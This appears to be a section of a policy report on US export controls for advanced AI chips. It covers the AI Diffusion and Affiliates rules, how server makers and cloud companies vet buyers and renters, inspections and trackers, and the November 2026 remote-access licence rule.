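### The AI Diffusion Rule and the Affiliates Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for eighteen months although BIS had said it would not enforce it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether BIS could do this by press release. On 12 May 2026 the GAO decided that the promise not to enforce was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, so it could not take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. The GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, so the decision had little effect on sales.

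The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case over a breach of export law. A chip sale in June 2025 that needed a licence only under the AI Diffusion Rule could in theory lead to a case until June 2030. The risk was probably small, because a later administration that tried to penalise such a sale would have to explain why the seller should not have believed BIS.

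BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, removes the uncertainty for new sales by formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and introducing the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. A seller must also find out more about its customers' customers, because it now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country, or to those companies' subsidiaries.

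Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined processing score of 12 million, equivalent to about 330 B200s, or some 42 servers with eight each. In its 2025 guidance, BIS had warned that such sales might need a licence if the seller knew that the customer would use the resulting AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The new requirement applies whether or not the use is military, which a server maker could rarely discover. It also requires "robust due diligence" on customers and their owners, much of which was previously only advised.

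The Affiliates Rule, published in September 2025, is still on hold. It would extend the restrictions on a listed company to any business at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, during trade negotiations with China. Days before the suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027.

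Until then, the restrictions generally apply only to companies listed by name. BIS still expects sellers to check for signs that an unlisted subsidiary will pass goods to its listed parent, according to the law firm Blank Rome. The suspension probably matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods, because sellers already need a license to supply those chips to any buyer whose ultimate parent is in China. It could matter more for ordinary servers and spare parts, and for joint ventures whose ultimate parent is outside China.

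### Whether the standard rewards not looking

A seller that asks few questions will see few red flags. The ban on self-blinding covers deliberate avoidance, but a company can also learn very little simply because it has a small compliance team and sells through distributors. Asking questions also leaves a record. If the seller that challenged English and Zheng had shipped the servers anyway, prosecutors could have used its emails against it. Some of Cadence's exports violated General Prohibition Ten because its legal team had already found the red flags.

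Yet Cadence also got into trouble for the earlier period, when, according to BIS, it knew of circumstances that should have led it to look harder. Avoiding the search would not have kept Cadence safe, and the lesson for a company's lawyers is to stop selling once they find a problem. It is also hard to stay ignorant in a large direct sale, because a server maker that delivers thousands of machines to one customer will normally learn something about the building, the power supply and who is paying.

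The size of the maximum penalty is not the main weakness. If a seller earns a gross margin *m* on a sale worth *V*, and *p* is the chance that it will have to pay the maximum civil penalty, the illegal sale is profitable on average only if

*mV > 2pV*, or *p < m / 2*

At Super Micro's 2024 gross margins of about 11% to 15.5%, an illegal sale would be profitable on average only if the chance of receiving the maximum fine, twice the sale's value, were below roughly 5.5% to 8%. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of chip smuggling is discovered. But BIS would still have to show that the seller knew, and it often settles for less than the maximum. None of the seven US smuggling cases names a large server maker as a defendant. The server makers could have been honest, or their knowledge could be hard to prove, and the public evidence does not settle which.

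Strict liability for everything that later happens to a server would remove the need to prove what the seller knew. A server maker would have to pay whether or not it had checked, so it would have a strong reason to check. But it would also have to pay when a careful check failed. Lenovo could have owed $21.6 million, twice the price of Hsu's first order, because he lied to its compliance team. Large server makers would probably turn away new companies and customers in countries with a reputation for smuggling, including many legitimate buyers. Some of that business would go to sellers that US agencies cannot easily reach.

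The criticism of the current standard is most convincing for sales through distributors, where a server maker can follow the rules and still not know who will use its machines. Strict liability would be a crude solution, because it penalises bad luck as well as carelessness. A duty to make particular inquiries, with a penalty for not making them, would be fairer. BIS would not have to prove the seller's state of mind, and a seller that had made the inquiries would have a defence. The certifications of January 2026 and the due diligence required since November move toward such a duty, but the certifications apply only to licensed sales to China, and a determined buyer can forge the documents that both rely on.

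## How server makers check buyers before and after a sale

Requiring server makers to ask specific questions would help only if dishonest buyers found the questions hard to answer. Server makers have already accepted false certificates and false end users, so the source of the evidence matters more than the number of questions. A buyer can forge anything it supplies itself, but if the seller gets the same information from a landlord, a bank or a company registry, the buyer must also deceive or corrupt that third party.

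### From first inquiry to shipment

A large direct sale gives a server maker several chances to learn about its customer, most of them before it builds the servers. The sale usually begins when the customer asks for a price and specifies the number of servers, the type of processor and a delivery date. At this stage the server maker may know little more than the customer's company name and country.

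Engineers then have to match the machines to the building where they will run. AI servers draw much more power than ordinary ones and give off more heat, so the engineers ask how much electricity each rack can supply and how the room is cooled. They also ask which network the servers will join. A customer with a real data centre employs someone who can answer in detail, while a front company has to make up a building or persuade the seller that the questions are unnecessary.

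The server maker may also learn whether its own staff, a system integrator or the customer will install the equipment. An outside installer is useful because it will notice if the machines never arrive. The maker learns less of this from sales of parts, such as Hsu's baseboards, which only had to be delivered by courier.

Before a server maker commits scarce chips to an order worth millions, its finance department will want the buyer's accounts, a credit check or a large deposit. Payments show which company holds the bank account and in which country, and a payment from a third party is a reason to ask who really wants the servers. The compliance staff screen the names, obtain an end-user certificate and decide whether the sale needs a licence. The factory records serial numbers as it builds and tests the machines, and the shipping papers name whoever will receive them. The seller can stop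 the order any time before the goods leave.

These facts can easily end up in different departments. An engineer may suspect that the customer has no room for the servers while a compliance officer holds a signed certificate naming a data centre. Unless somebody compares the two, the company won't notice the problem.

A server maker that sells through a distributor has far less information to compare. The distributor may order standard machines for stock, and a reseller then handles the customer's site and payment. Many hardware makers offer resellers a better price for naming the end customer in advance, a practice called deal registration. This can give the server maker a name to screen, but the name comes from a reseller that wants the discount.

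A billing address is a poor guide to where servers end up. According to Fortune (2025), customers using Singapore as a billing location generated about 18% of Nvidia's revenue, while shipments to Singapore accounted for only 1–2%. Most of the difference is probably ordinary business by companies that buy through a regional office, so a seller can't tell from a Singapore invoice alone whether a customer is legitimate.

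According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), the BIS rules require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain. That is stricter than the general guidance, under which a seller usually need not inquire until a red flag appears.

### Which checks use independent evidence

Avellar and Grunewald report that exporters mostly check buyers by collecting documents and basic information, such as the customer's address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. Some also compare the answers with local business registries. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would also collect the names of directors and significant shareholders, the percentage each owner holds, the intended use and the address of every facility.

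| Check | What it can establish | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List screening | Whether the buyer or its owners are on a restricted list | US government | New and renamed companies are missing |
| End-user certificate | What the buyer has promised | The buyer | A liar will sign it |
| Ownership search | Registered owners, directors and former names | Registries and commercial databases | Nominees and secretive jurisdictions |
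| Line-of-business check | Whether the buyer plausibly needs AI servers | Registries, annual reports | A front company can call itself a cloud company |
| Site check | Whether the space, power and cooling exist | Landlord, data-centre operator or power company | Useless if the buyer passes on the documents |
| Financial check | Who is paying, and whether the buyer can afford the order | Banks, auditors, credit agencies | Legitimate prepayments can look the same |
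| Serial-number record | Which machines the seller sent to which address | The server maker's factory | It gives no later location |

List screening is cheap and largely automatic. Avellar and Grunewald name five lists that sellers should search: the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists, and separate lists of denied, unverified and military buyers. But a listing can come late. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported more chips than Nvidia could find at its sites. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) reports that the company became an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023 and that US authorities began investigating it the following year. Nvidia put it on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. BIS did not add it to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, so a seller that relied on that list would have cleared it for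 three years.

End-user certificates are weak evidence about where a server will go, but they can help authorities punish a buyer later. In the Singapore fraud case, the accused include the chief executive and chief operating officer of Aperia Cloud Services. According to Singapore Law Watch's *Man allegedly linked to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*, the pair are charged with falsely telling Dell and Super Micro in 2024 that the servers would stay with the authorised users. The false statement is itself the alleged offence, so Singapore can prosecute it without enforcing American export law. But the investigation followed an anonymous tip, and by then the servers had gone to Malaysia.

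An ownership search matters more, because whether a sale needs a licence can depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Sellers can learn a good deal about ownership from registries. Megaspeed's filings show that it began in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023. Thairath, a Thai news outlet, describes the original parent as a major Chinese gaming company, which sold the Singapore business five months after the first US chip controls.

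A seller that found this history in late 2023 would have had good reason to check who owned the company by then. The registry would have listed another Singaporean company, Swiftdata, which took over the founder's stake that year. To decide whether Swiftdata was acting for someone else, the seller would have needed evidence that a registry may not hold. Commercial screening services that map corporate connections can help, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that these services are only as reliable as their data.

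Even a buyer's good reputation may prove little. The Edge Singapore reported in May 2026 that, according to people familiar with the Super Micro case, the buyer that prosecutors call Company-1 is OBON, a Bangkok company with a key role in Thailand's national AI effort. The same people named Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, as one of several final customers. Reuters' *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) could not immediately verify the account, and Alibaba denied any business relationship with OBON or Super Micro. If the identification is right, routine background research would have shown that the buyer had official connections and an obvious use for AI servers. Checking buyers' lines of business would have caught Janford Realtor, the property company in the Florida case, but probably not OBON or Aperia.

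Checking where a buyer's money comes from can reveal more. A source told Reuters that Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing power in Southeast Asia, and received a claim on some of their assets in return. Such prepayments are common, according to the same source, and renting to Chinese customers outside China was generally legal. Megaspeed has not been found to have broken the rules, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Still, a server maker that knew where the money came from could have asked whether Alibaba would only use the machines remotely or might end up holding them.

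Serial numbers can help identify hardware after a sale. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), US investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. When a server maker sold the finished machine, its factory and shipping records should identify the hardware more precisely than the chip designer's can. The buyer's records may be less detailed. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although BIS requires both logs and six-monthly reports from data centres in a special pre-approval programme.

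### Testing whether an order is plausible

A server maker can also work out how much electricity a customer would need to run everything it has ordered:

*number of servers = amount spent ÷ price per server*

*power needed = number of servers × power per server*

Company-1's purchases illustrate this, but only roughly, because prosecutors have not published a full list of models and prices. In the case against Greg Lui, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent would buy about 8,900 servers. Nvidia specifies a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for its DGX H100, a server with eight H100s. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, 8,900 servers would need about 90 megawatts, not counting cooling.

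Newer servers use more power, but they also cost more, so the same budget buys fewer of them, which partly offsets the increase in total power. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* reports that servers with B300 processors sell for around $1 million in China, close to double the US list price. At $500,000 a server, Company-1 would have received 5,000 servers, which would need 70 megawatts at 14 kilowatts each.

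A capacity of 70 to 90 megawatts is hard to fake because it requires a substantial grid connection, which the power company and the data-centre operator would both know about. The seller could ask them directly instead of accepting a lease from the customer. It could also start checking before orders reach $2.5 billion, by keeping a running total of the capacity they require. Company-1 spent at least $2.4 billion in eighteen months, an average of $133 million a month, so at Lui's price it needed almost 5 megawatts of new capacity every month.

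The same arithmetic can test an inspection report. Super Micro's audit in August 2025 covered 2,107 units. If each unit was a server, the audit accounted for about $590 million of purchases at Lui's price, or $1.05 billion at $500,000 each. Unless the audit was meant to cover only some of the orders, someone at Super Micro should have asked where the rest of the $2.5 billion in purchases was.

Customs records provide an independent check on Megaspeed. Thairath reports that Malaysian and Indonesian data show it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. In servers of eight, the 136,000 processors would need about 170 megawatts, and the 50,000 that Nvidia could not account for would need more than 60 megawatts. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying the company had found no evidence of diversion.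 Hardware can also sit in storage while a building is unfinished. The gap is a reason to look for the machines, but it does not prove that they went to China.

A sudden change in a customer's finances calls for similar questions. One Singapore customer's balance sheet reportedly grew from $33 million to $3 billion in a year. Megaspeed is an obvious candidate, but the available figures do not establish that it is this customer. Its Malaysian subsidiary alone had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit, about $2.2 billion, at the end of 2024. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes internal records of about $13.3 billion in deals over two years, including billions in refundable deposits from Apex. If Company-1 is OBON in Bangkok, it is a different company from the Singapore customer.

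The growth in the customer's balance sheet could have an innocent explanation. A refundable deposit adds cash to a company's assets and an equal debt to its liabilities, so its balance sheet can grow enormously before it earns anything. The seller needs to know who supplied the money and what they expect in return.

The plausibility test works best on very large orders. Lui's 27 servers would need about 270 kilowatts, which many ordinary data centres could supply. Smugglers can therefore defeat the test by dividing their purchases among several buyers and server makers, so that each maker sees only a modest order. They must then create more companies and false stories, but a server maker acting alone cannot add its competitors' sales to its own.

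### Checking machines after delivery

Pre-sale checks cannot show what happens to a server once it arrives. Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways of finding out, and the table gives their ratings for access and effectiveness. They assessed costs only in words, so the cost column summarises their remarks.

| Method | Cost | Access required | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Software could do much of the reading | Not invasive | Low |
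| Site visit | High, because of travel and labour | Invasive | High |
| Inspection by fixed cameras | Lower than a visit | Relatively invasive, but only during setup | Medium |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Lower than a visit | Relatively invasive | Medium |
| Random return request | No travel for inspectors, but needs secure storage and trained staff | Relatively invasive | High |

A method rated "high" would be hard to evade even for an organisation with state backing. A sophisticated buyer could evade a "medium" method, and a moderately resourced buyer could defeat a "low" method on its own. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not on experiments.

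Document tracing has two stages. A reviewer first compares the invoice, purchase order and end-user statement with the licence, if there is one. The reviewer then compares them with evidence that the goods moved as declared, such as the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving report. The second stage is stronger because some of its records come from the shipping company. But a smuggler who sends the servers to the declared address and moves them a week later will pass both stages.

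An inspector at the site can compare serial numbers with the list of what should be there. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend that the company name its representatives beforehand so the inspector can check their credentials, and that inspectors look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. These steps respond to the alleged use of replicas in the Super Micro case. The "high" rating depends on inspectors making these further checks as well as comparing serial numbers.

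The cost of a visit matters less for a large sale. Suppose a visit costs $20,000. On an order for 100 servers at $500,000 each, a server maker with a gross margin of 11% earns $5.5 million in gross profit, and the visit costs 0.4% of that. On an order for two servers, it would cost 18%. Server makers could reasonably visit every large customer in a high-risk country, but they would need a cheaper check for small ones.

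Video is the obvious alternative. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing fixed cameras in view of one another, so that anyone who tampers with one is recorded by another. A cryptographic certificate stored in each camera would help to show that the footage came from that device. For a live tour, an employee carries a camera around the building and follows the auditor's instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Unexpected requests make it harder to use a recording or an AI-generated video, but they do not show whether a box that looks like a server contains a working one.

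The researchers also draw a warning from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s partly because it concentrated on particular facilities. AI chips are easier to account for in one respect, because Iraq could hide its own production, while smugglers have to buy restricted chips that somebody else made and counted. If inspectors know every serial number that should be in a building, they can tell that chips are missing without finding the secret data centre in China where they ended up. Without such a list, they may see thousands of genuine servers and not realise that thousands more are missing.

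Random return requests would let BIS check chips without inspecting a building. BIS would pick chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine the chips and send them back. Avellar and Grunewald think this would disturb data centres very little, since operators already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s in which about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. BIS could also lend the owner spare chips.

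The idea is harder to apply to some newer machines. In Nvidia's GB200 racks, two AI processors share a board with a central processor, so an owner would probably have to send the whole board. Meeting the short deadline would not prove that a module was already in Malaysia, because a courier might be able to bring one from southern China within two days, though collecting 30 from machines in use would be much harder. BIS would also need a registry of who owns which chip, and foreign resellers might not report their sales.

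Both site visits and return requests depend on sampling. If a share *q* of the chips is missing and an inspector checks *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

*P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

If 10% of the chips are missing, a random sample of 30 has a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of revealing a loss. The size of the data centre hardly matters as long as it holds far more than 30 chips. If only 1% are missing, a sample of 30 has a 26% chance of revealing a loss, and an inspector would need to check about 300 chips to raise that to 95%.

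The inspector also has to choose the chips independently. Smugglers usually take whole servers, so checking all 32 chips in four servers amounts to a sample of four and finds a 10% loss only 34% of the time. Checking one chip in each of 30 servers is much better.

The most important assumption behind the 96% figure is that the inspector will recognise a replica as a missing chip. If nobody does, the chance of finding the gap is zero, however large the sample. If the inspector's test has a 50% chance of exposing the type of replica in use, the overall chance falls to about 48%. A larger sample would barely improve it, because if one replica passes the test, the others probably will too. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers may therefore be more useful than reading several hundred more labels. Remote location checks can test working chips more often.

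Avellar and Grunewald assign physical inspections to BIS or accredited auditors rather than to the exporter. A server maker's own staff would have a conflict of interest, because the company hopes the customer will buy more. The server maker can still supply the serial numbers and use the sales contract to require the customer to admit an inspector.

### Trackers in server shipments

US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which summarises a Reuters investigation. They often hid the devices in the packaging of servers from makers including Dell and Super Micro, and in at least one case inside the servers themselves. Some of the larger trackers were about the size of a smartphone. Sources believed BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations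 took part.

A tracker provides evidence of a shipment's location that does not depend on the buyer's documents. It also works in transit, when a server has no power and location checks built into its chips cannot operate. If a shipment declared for Kuala Lumpur turns up in Shenzhen, investigators have a reason to demand the seller's records. They would still need other evidence to show who planned the diversion and whether the seller knew about it.

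According to SiliconANGLE, smugglers routinely check Dell and Super Micro servers for tracking devices and have sometimes removed trackers from the packaging. Trackers therefore seem better suited to investigating particular suspects than to supervising the whole trade.

It is unclear how much the server makers helped. Dell said it was "not aware" of any such government initiative, and Super Micro said it does not discuss its security practices. Nvidia said it does not put secret tracking devices in its products. Officials may have acted without telling the companies, or may have told only a few employees.

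### Nvidia's checks on its partners

Nvidia used to rely heavily on server makers to inspect customers. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* reports that Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro to make spot checks in Southeast Asia after questions from the Commerce Department. Five people involved in smuggling told the news site The Information that they had evaded Super Micro's inspections. They may have exaggerated, but their claim is consistent with what prosecutors later alleged about Company-1.

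In 2026 Nvidia took over more of the checking. Its employees now visit customers' data centres, verify their contracts and interview end users, while the Commerce Department provides oversight and political support. Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, attributes the change partly to the investigations of Super Micro. Reuters' *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports* describes a shorter list of approved buyers in Asia.

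A shared list stops a buyer that Dell refuses from going to Super Micro, but it also gives one supplier a great deal of power. The Next Web points to the commercial cost in Southeast Asia, one of the fastest-growing markets for AI infrastructure, where legitimate companies may also be excluded.

Nvidia had also reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. This requirement might reduce Chinese companies' influence over a genuine cloud business, but it is a poor test for smuggling because a front company can report having no revenue from China.

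On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software identifies chips and confirms where they are. Park (2026), of the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that visits after the sale will continue and that the software runs on more than 100,000 data-centre processors. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's count, which includes other designers' products. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, described a monitoring programme that cloud companies must join to qualify as official partners.

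Nvidia is also creating three senior posts, for compliance, security and global intelligence, that will report to the chief executive (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). At Super Micro, by contrast, the acting chief compliance officer reports to the general counsel. Direct access to the chief executive should make it easier to defend an unpopular hold on an order, provided the chief executive is willing to lose the sale.

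Outsiders have reason to be cautious about relying on Nvidia. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) describes reports that US officials had found gaps in the company's due diligence. A 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee questioned whether reports of diversion had led Nvidia's board to examine its customer checks. Nvidia had accepted Megaspeed as an official partner, and Taiwanese prosecutors accuse one of its managers of helping to divert servers.

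The stricter checks reduce what server makers can add. If Nvidia has already visited a Malaysian data centre and interviewed its users, Dell may learn little from its own visit. A server maker could still notice that an order does not fit the building, or that the serial numbers on a repair request belong to machines sold elsewhere. Server makers also remain the main check on sales outside Nvidia's new requirements for foreign neoclouds, such as Lenovo's sale to Hao Global in Texas.

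## Cloud companies and resellers that rent out computing power

Site visits and serial numbers can show that a server is where the seller sent it, but not who is using it. A company in Shanghai can rent a server in Malaysia and run its programs on it over the internet while the hardware stays at the location listed in the export papers. This was usually legal until November 2026, and it let Chinese companies use chips that US law barred them from buying.

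### Cloud companies, resellers and fronts

Chinese customers can get computing power from companies that call themselves clouds in three ways, and the law treats them differently.

A genuine cloud company may own chips outside China and rent them to a Chinese customer. The Freshfields law firm briefing *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (July 2026) still described this kind of access as lawful. Since 19 November, a company that knowingly supplies chips to a data centre doing a lot of this business has needed a licence, though small rentals still don't need one.

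A customer may rent computing power from a cloud reseller instead of directly from the owner of the chips. The reseller rents capacity, passes it on whole or in parts, and bills customers itself. The November rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so adding a reseller does not exempt a large rental. But a reseller can keep the owner from learning that the customer is Chinese, and a company's liability often depends on what it knew.

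A front company pretends to be a neocloud so that it can buy servers, then has them shipped to China. It can pass as genuine because a real new cloud company may also have few staff, no history and a good reason to want thousands of chips. Singapore has charged two executives of Aperia Cloud Services over what, if the charges are true, was a similar scheme. Sending restricted chips to China without a licence was illegal long before the November rule.

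| Arrangement | Where the chips run | Law in December 2026 | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company rents to a Chinese customer | Outside China | Generally legal below the threshold; above it, supplying the chips needs a licence | Whether some large rentals before November already needed one |
| Reseller sells another company's capacity to a Chinese customer | Outside China | The same threshold applies | How much the owner should know about the reseller's customers |
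| Front company buys servers and sends them to China | In China | Illegal without a licence | Who knew, and where the servers went |

The older restriction on support for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence applies to rentals of any size. Avellar and Grunewald explain that it can also cover Americans who help train the models. A cloud company will rarely know that a customer is planning such work, so the restriction does little to limit ordinary commercial rentals.

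### How the November rule reaches a rental

BIS has been trying since 2009 to explain how export controls apply to cloud computing, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS's position in January 2026 was that providing a cloud service is not an export. The November rule avoids this problem by regulating the supply of chips to the data centre.

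The threshold, a combined processing score of 12 million, is low for a commercial data centre. Five of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks would exceed it, and so would 42 ordinary B200 servers, which use about 0.6 megawatts before cooling. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that BIS's 2025 guidance had suggested extra scrutiny for data centres able to run at least 10 megawatts of AI servers. Server makers that have investigated only customers that large will now also have to ask much smaller ones whom they serve.

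Suppose a Japanese cloud company buys 100 servers, containing 800 B200s, for customers in Japan. The server maker needs no licence. A year later the cloud company rents 400 of the chips to a firm in Shanghai. Their combined score is about 14.4 million, so the cloud company needs a licence even though the hardware has not moved. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement covers changes of use after the original export, even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the first sale. The server maker is not at fault unless it knew of the plan when it sold the machines. Renting out only 300 chips, with a combined score of 10.8 million, would not require a licence.

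BIS calculates a combined score for "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator could keep its Chinese business at several unconnected sites, each below the threshold. Training one large model across those sites would be hard, but each site could still answer users' questions with its own copy of a finished model, so the rule restricts training more effectively than everyday use.

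The rule also covers US-origin chips inside foreign-made machines, so it applies to a server maker in Taiwan even if the American part is only a small share of the finished product.

Data centres that were already doing this business above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to operators that plan to buy more American chips, but less so to those that already have all they want. BIS will review applications case by case. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

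According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the exemption for American companies in Malaysia and the four other countries where chip exports now need a licence depends on monthly reports to BIS. The exemption does not cover the remote-access requirement. An American cloud company could equip a site in Malaysia without a licence, but its supplier would need one if it knew the site would serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

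Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". BIS presents the new control as a "logical extension" of the existing one, which already required a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese parents. One could argue that the chips in a Malaysian data centre built for a single Chinese tenant were exported for that tenant, and so needed a licence. The opposing argument is that the cloud company was the user, and that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. The answer could matter a great deal to server makers and anyone else who supplied such a data centre before November, because the government has five years to bring a case.

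### Offshore rentals and the Megaspeed case

Most of what is publicly known about large rentals in Southeast Asia comes from the investigation of Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Singaporean company provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in the region, including some in Malaysia. Its customers include Alibaba's subsidiary Apex.

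Megaspeed is difficult to classify because its rentals to Apex were generally legal at the time, but US authorities suspect it of also sending chips to China without a licence, which was illegal. In June 2025, Commerce Department agents and Singaporean police checked its sites and interviewed its former leader, Alice Huang. The US Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated "potential false declarations" about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. These investigations have not led to a finding that Megaspeed broke the law.

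A busy rental business could provide good cover for diversion, since it gives the company a real reason to import thousands of servers. Nvidia could not find 50,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites, which may mean they were smuggled. It did find another 86,000, which suggests how large legal rentals may have become. If Chinese customers used all 86,000, which is uncertain, Megaspeed alone gave them access to nearly a fifth as many chips as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

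The evidence on Chinese customers who reach cloud companies through resellers is much thinner. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cite reports that customers linked to China have hidden their identities behind intermediaries in places with permissive rules. The memo does not name the companies or estimate how much computing power they obtained. It supports the claim that resellers can hide a customer but does not show how common this is.

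### What the owner of the chips can see

A cloud company keeps learning about its customers while they use its machines, whereas a server maker learns most of what it will know about a customer before delivery. The cloud company knows which account is using which machines, how many chips the account has reserved and for how long, and which bank pays the bill. It can also record the network address from which each user logs in. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* recommends keeping logs of who used the system, when and from where, because investigators may later ask for them.

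This information has limits. A bill for 500 chips over two months does not show whether the customer trained a language model or simulated the weather. To work that out, a provider needs much more detailed data about how the machines communicate and when they are busy. Users can also log in through a network in another country, so a Singaporean network address does not prove that the user is in Singapore.

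When a reseller rents out the computing power, the owner may see only one account and one company paying for it. The monthly bill could be the same whether the reseller has forty small local customers or one large customer in Beijing. Usage patterns can help the owner distinguish the two, because forty small customers will start and stop at different times, while a large training run keeps hundreds of chips working together for weeks. But a reseller's only client may well be legitimate, so signs of a single large user are a reason to ask for the client's name, not proof of evasion.

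The owner could require the reseller to identify any customer that rents more than a certain amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster suggests that contracts include rights to audit, grounds for suspending service and a duty to cooperate with checks on how the chips are used. If the reseller also had to put these terms in its contracts with customers, the owner could trace a suspicious account to the real user. The terms help only if the owner uses them. A reseller's promise that it has no Chinese customers has the same weakness as an end-user certificate, because a dishonest reseller will sign it.

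Morgan Lewis warns that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. It suggests that the cloud company and the customer instead each promise to give the other the accurate information it needs to follow the laws that apply to it. The cloud company would then get the information it needs without asking the customer to accept US jurisdiction, but the contract would be less certain.

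### Checking a customer for computing power

The checks on a cloud customer start like those on a hardware buyer, but they can continue for as long as the customer rents. A thorough procedure would have five steps:

1. **Identity.** The cloud company collects the customer's registered name, number and address and compares them with official records. Avellar and Grunewald would also have the customer declare its line of business, what it intends to run and where, and acknowledge which uses are prohibited.
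2. **Ownership.** It traces the customer's owners up to the ultimate parent. Apex is registered in Singapore but belongs to Alibaba, so under the November rule it counts as a Chinese customer.
3. **Usage threshold.** It adds up what the customer and its affiliates rent. Above a set amount, it asks more questions and looks for evidence that does not come from the customer.
4. **Reporting.** It tells the government about large or suspicious customers, under a legal duty or voluntarily.
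5. **Refusal.** It turns the customer away, limits the rental or cuts off access until the questions have answers.

A commercial conflict is most likely at steps four and five, because the cloud company may be reporting one of its best customers. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), an article by the news agency IANS. A voluntary system would mainly help companies that already want to report, and would not get a neocloud that depends on one Chinese tenant for most of its revenue to report that tenant.

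To check that cloud companies are applying a threshold honestly, Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits". Every six months the cloud company would go through its allocation logs and bills and calculate how much computing each large customer had received:

*total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips*

Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the customer actually achieved. A customer that ran 1,000 B200s for 90 days at 40% utilisation would have used

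*4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 1,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations*

The company would then add up all the customer's jobs, check the total against the chip-hours it billed, and send a report to BIS or an accredited auditor. If it had not measured utilisation, it could assume a standard value or estimate one from power consumption, but any error in that figure would carry over to the report. For example, if the company assumed 40% and the true figure was 20%, the report would show twice as much computing as the customer used.

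A total like this measures computing over a period, whereas the November threshold measures capacity at one time. A customer that rents 300 B200s for a year stays under the threshold, while one that rents 600 for three months exceeds it. At the same utilisation, though, the first customer gets twice as much computing. Capacity is easier to check when a server maker sells the machines, because nobody yet knows how long the customer will run them. The total is more useful for judging how large a model a customer could have trained.

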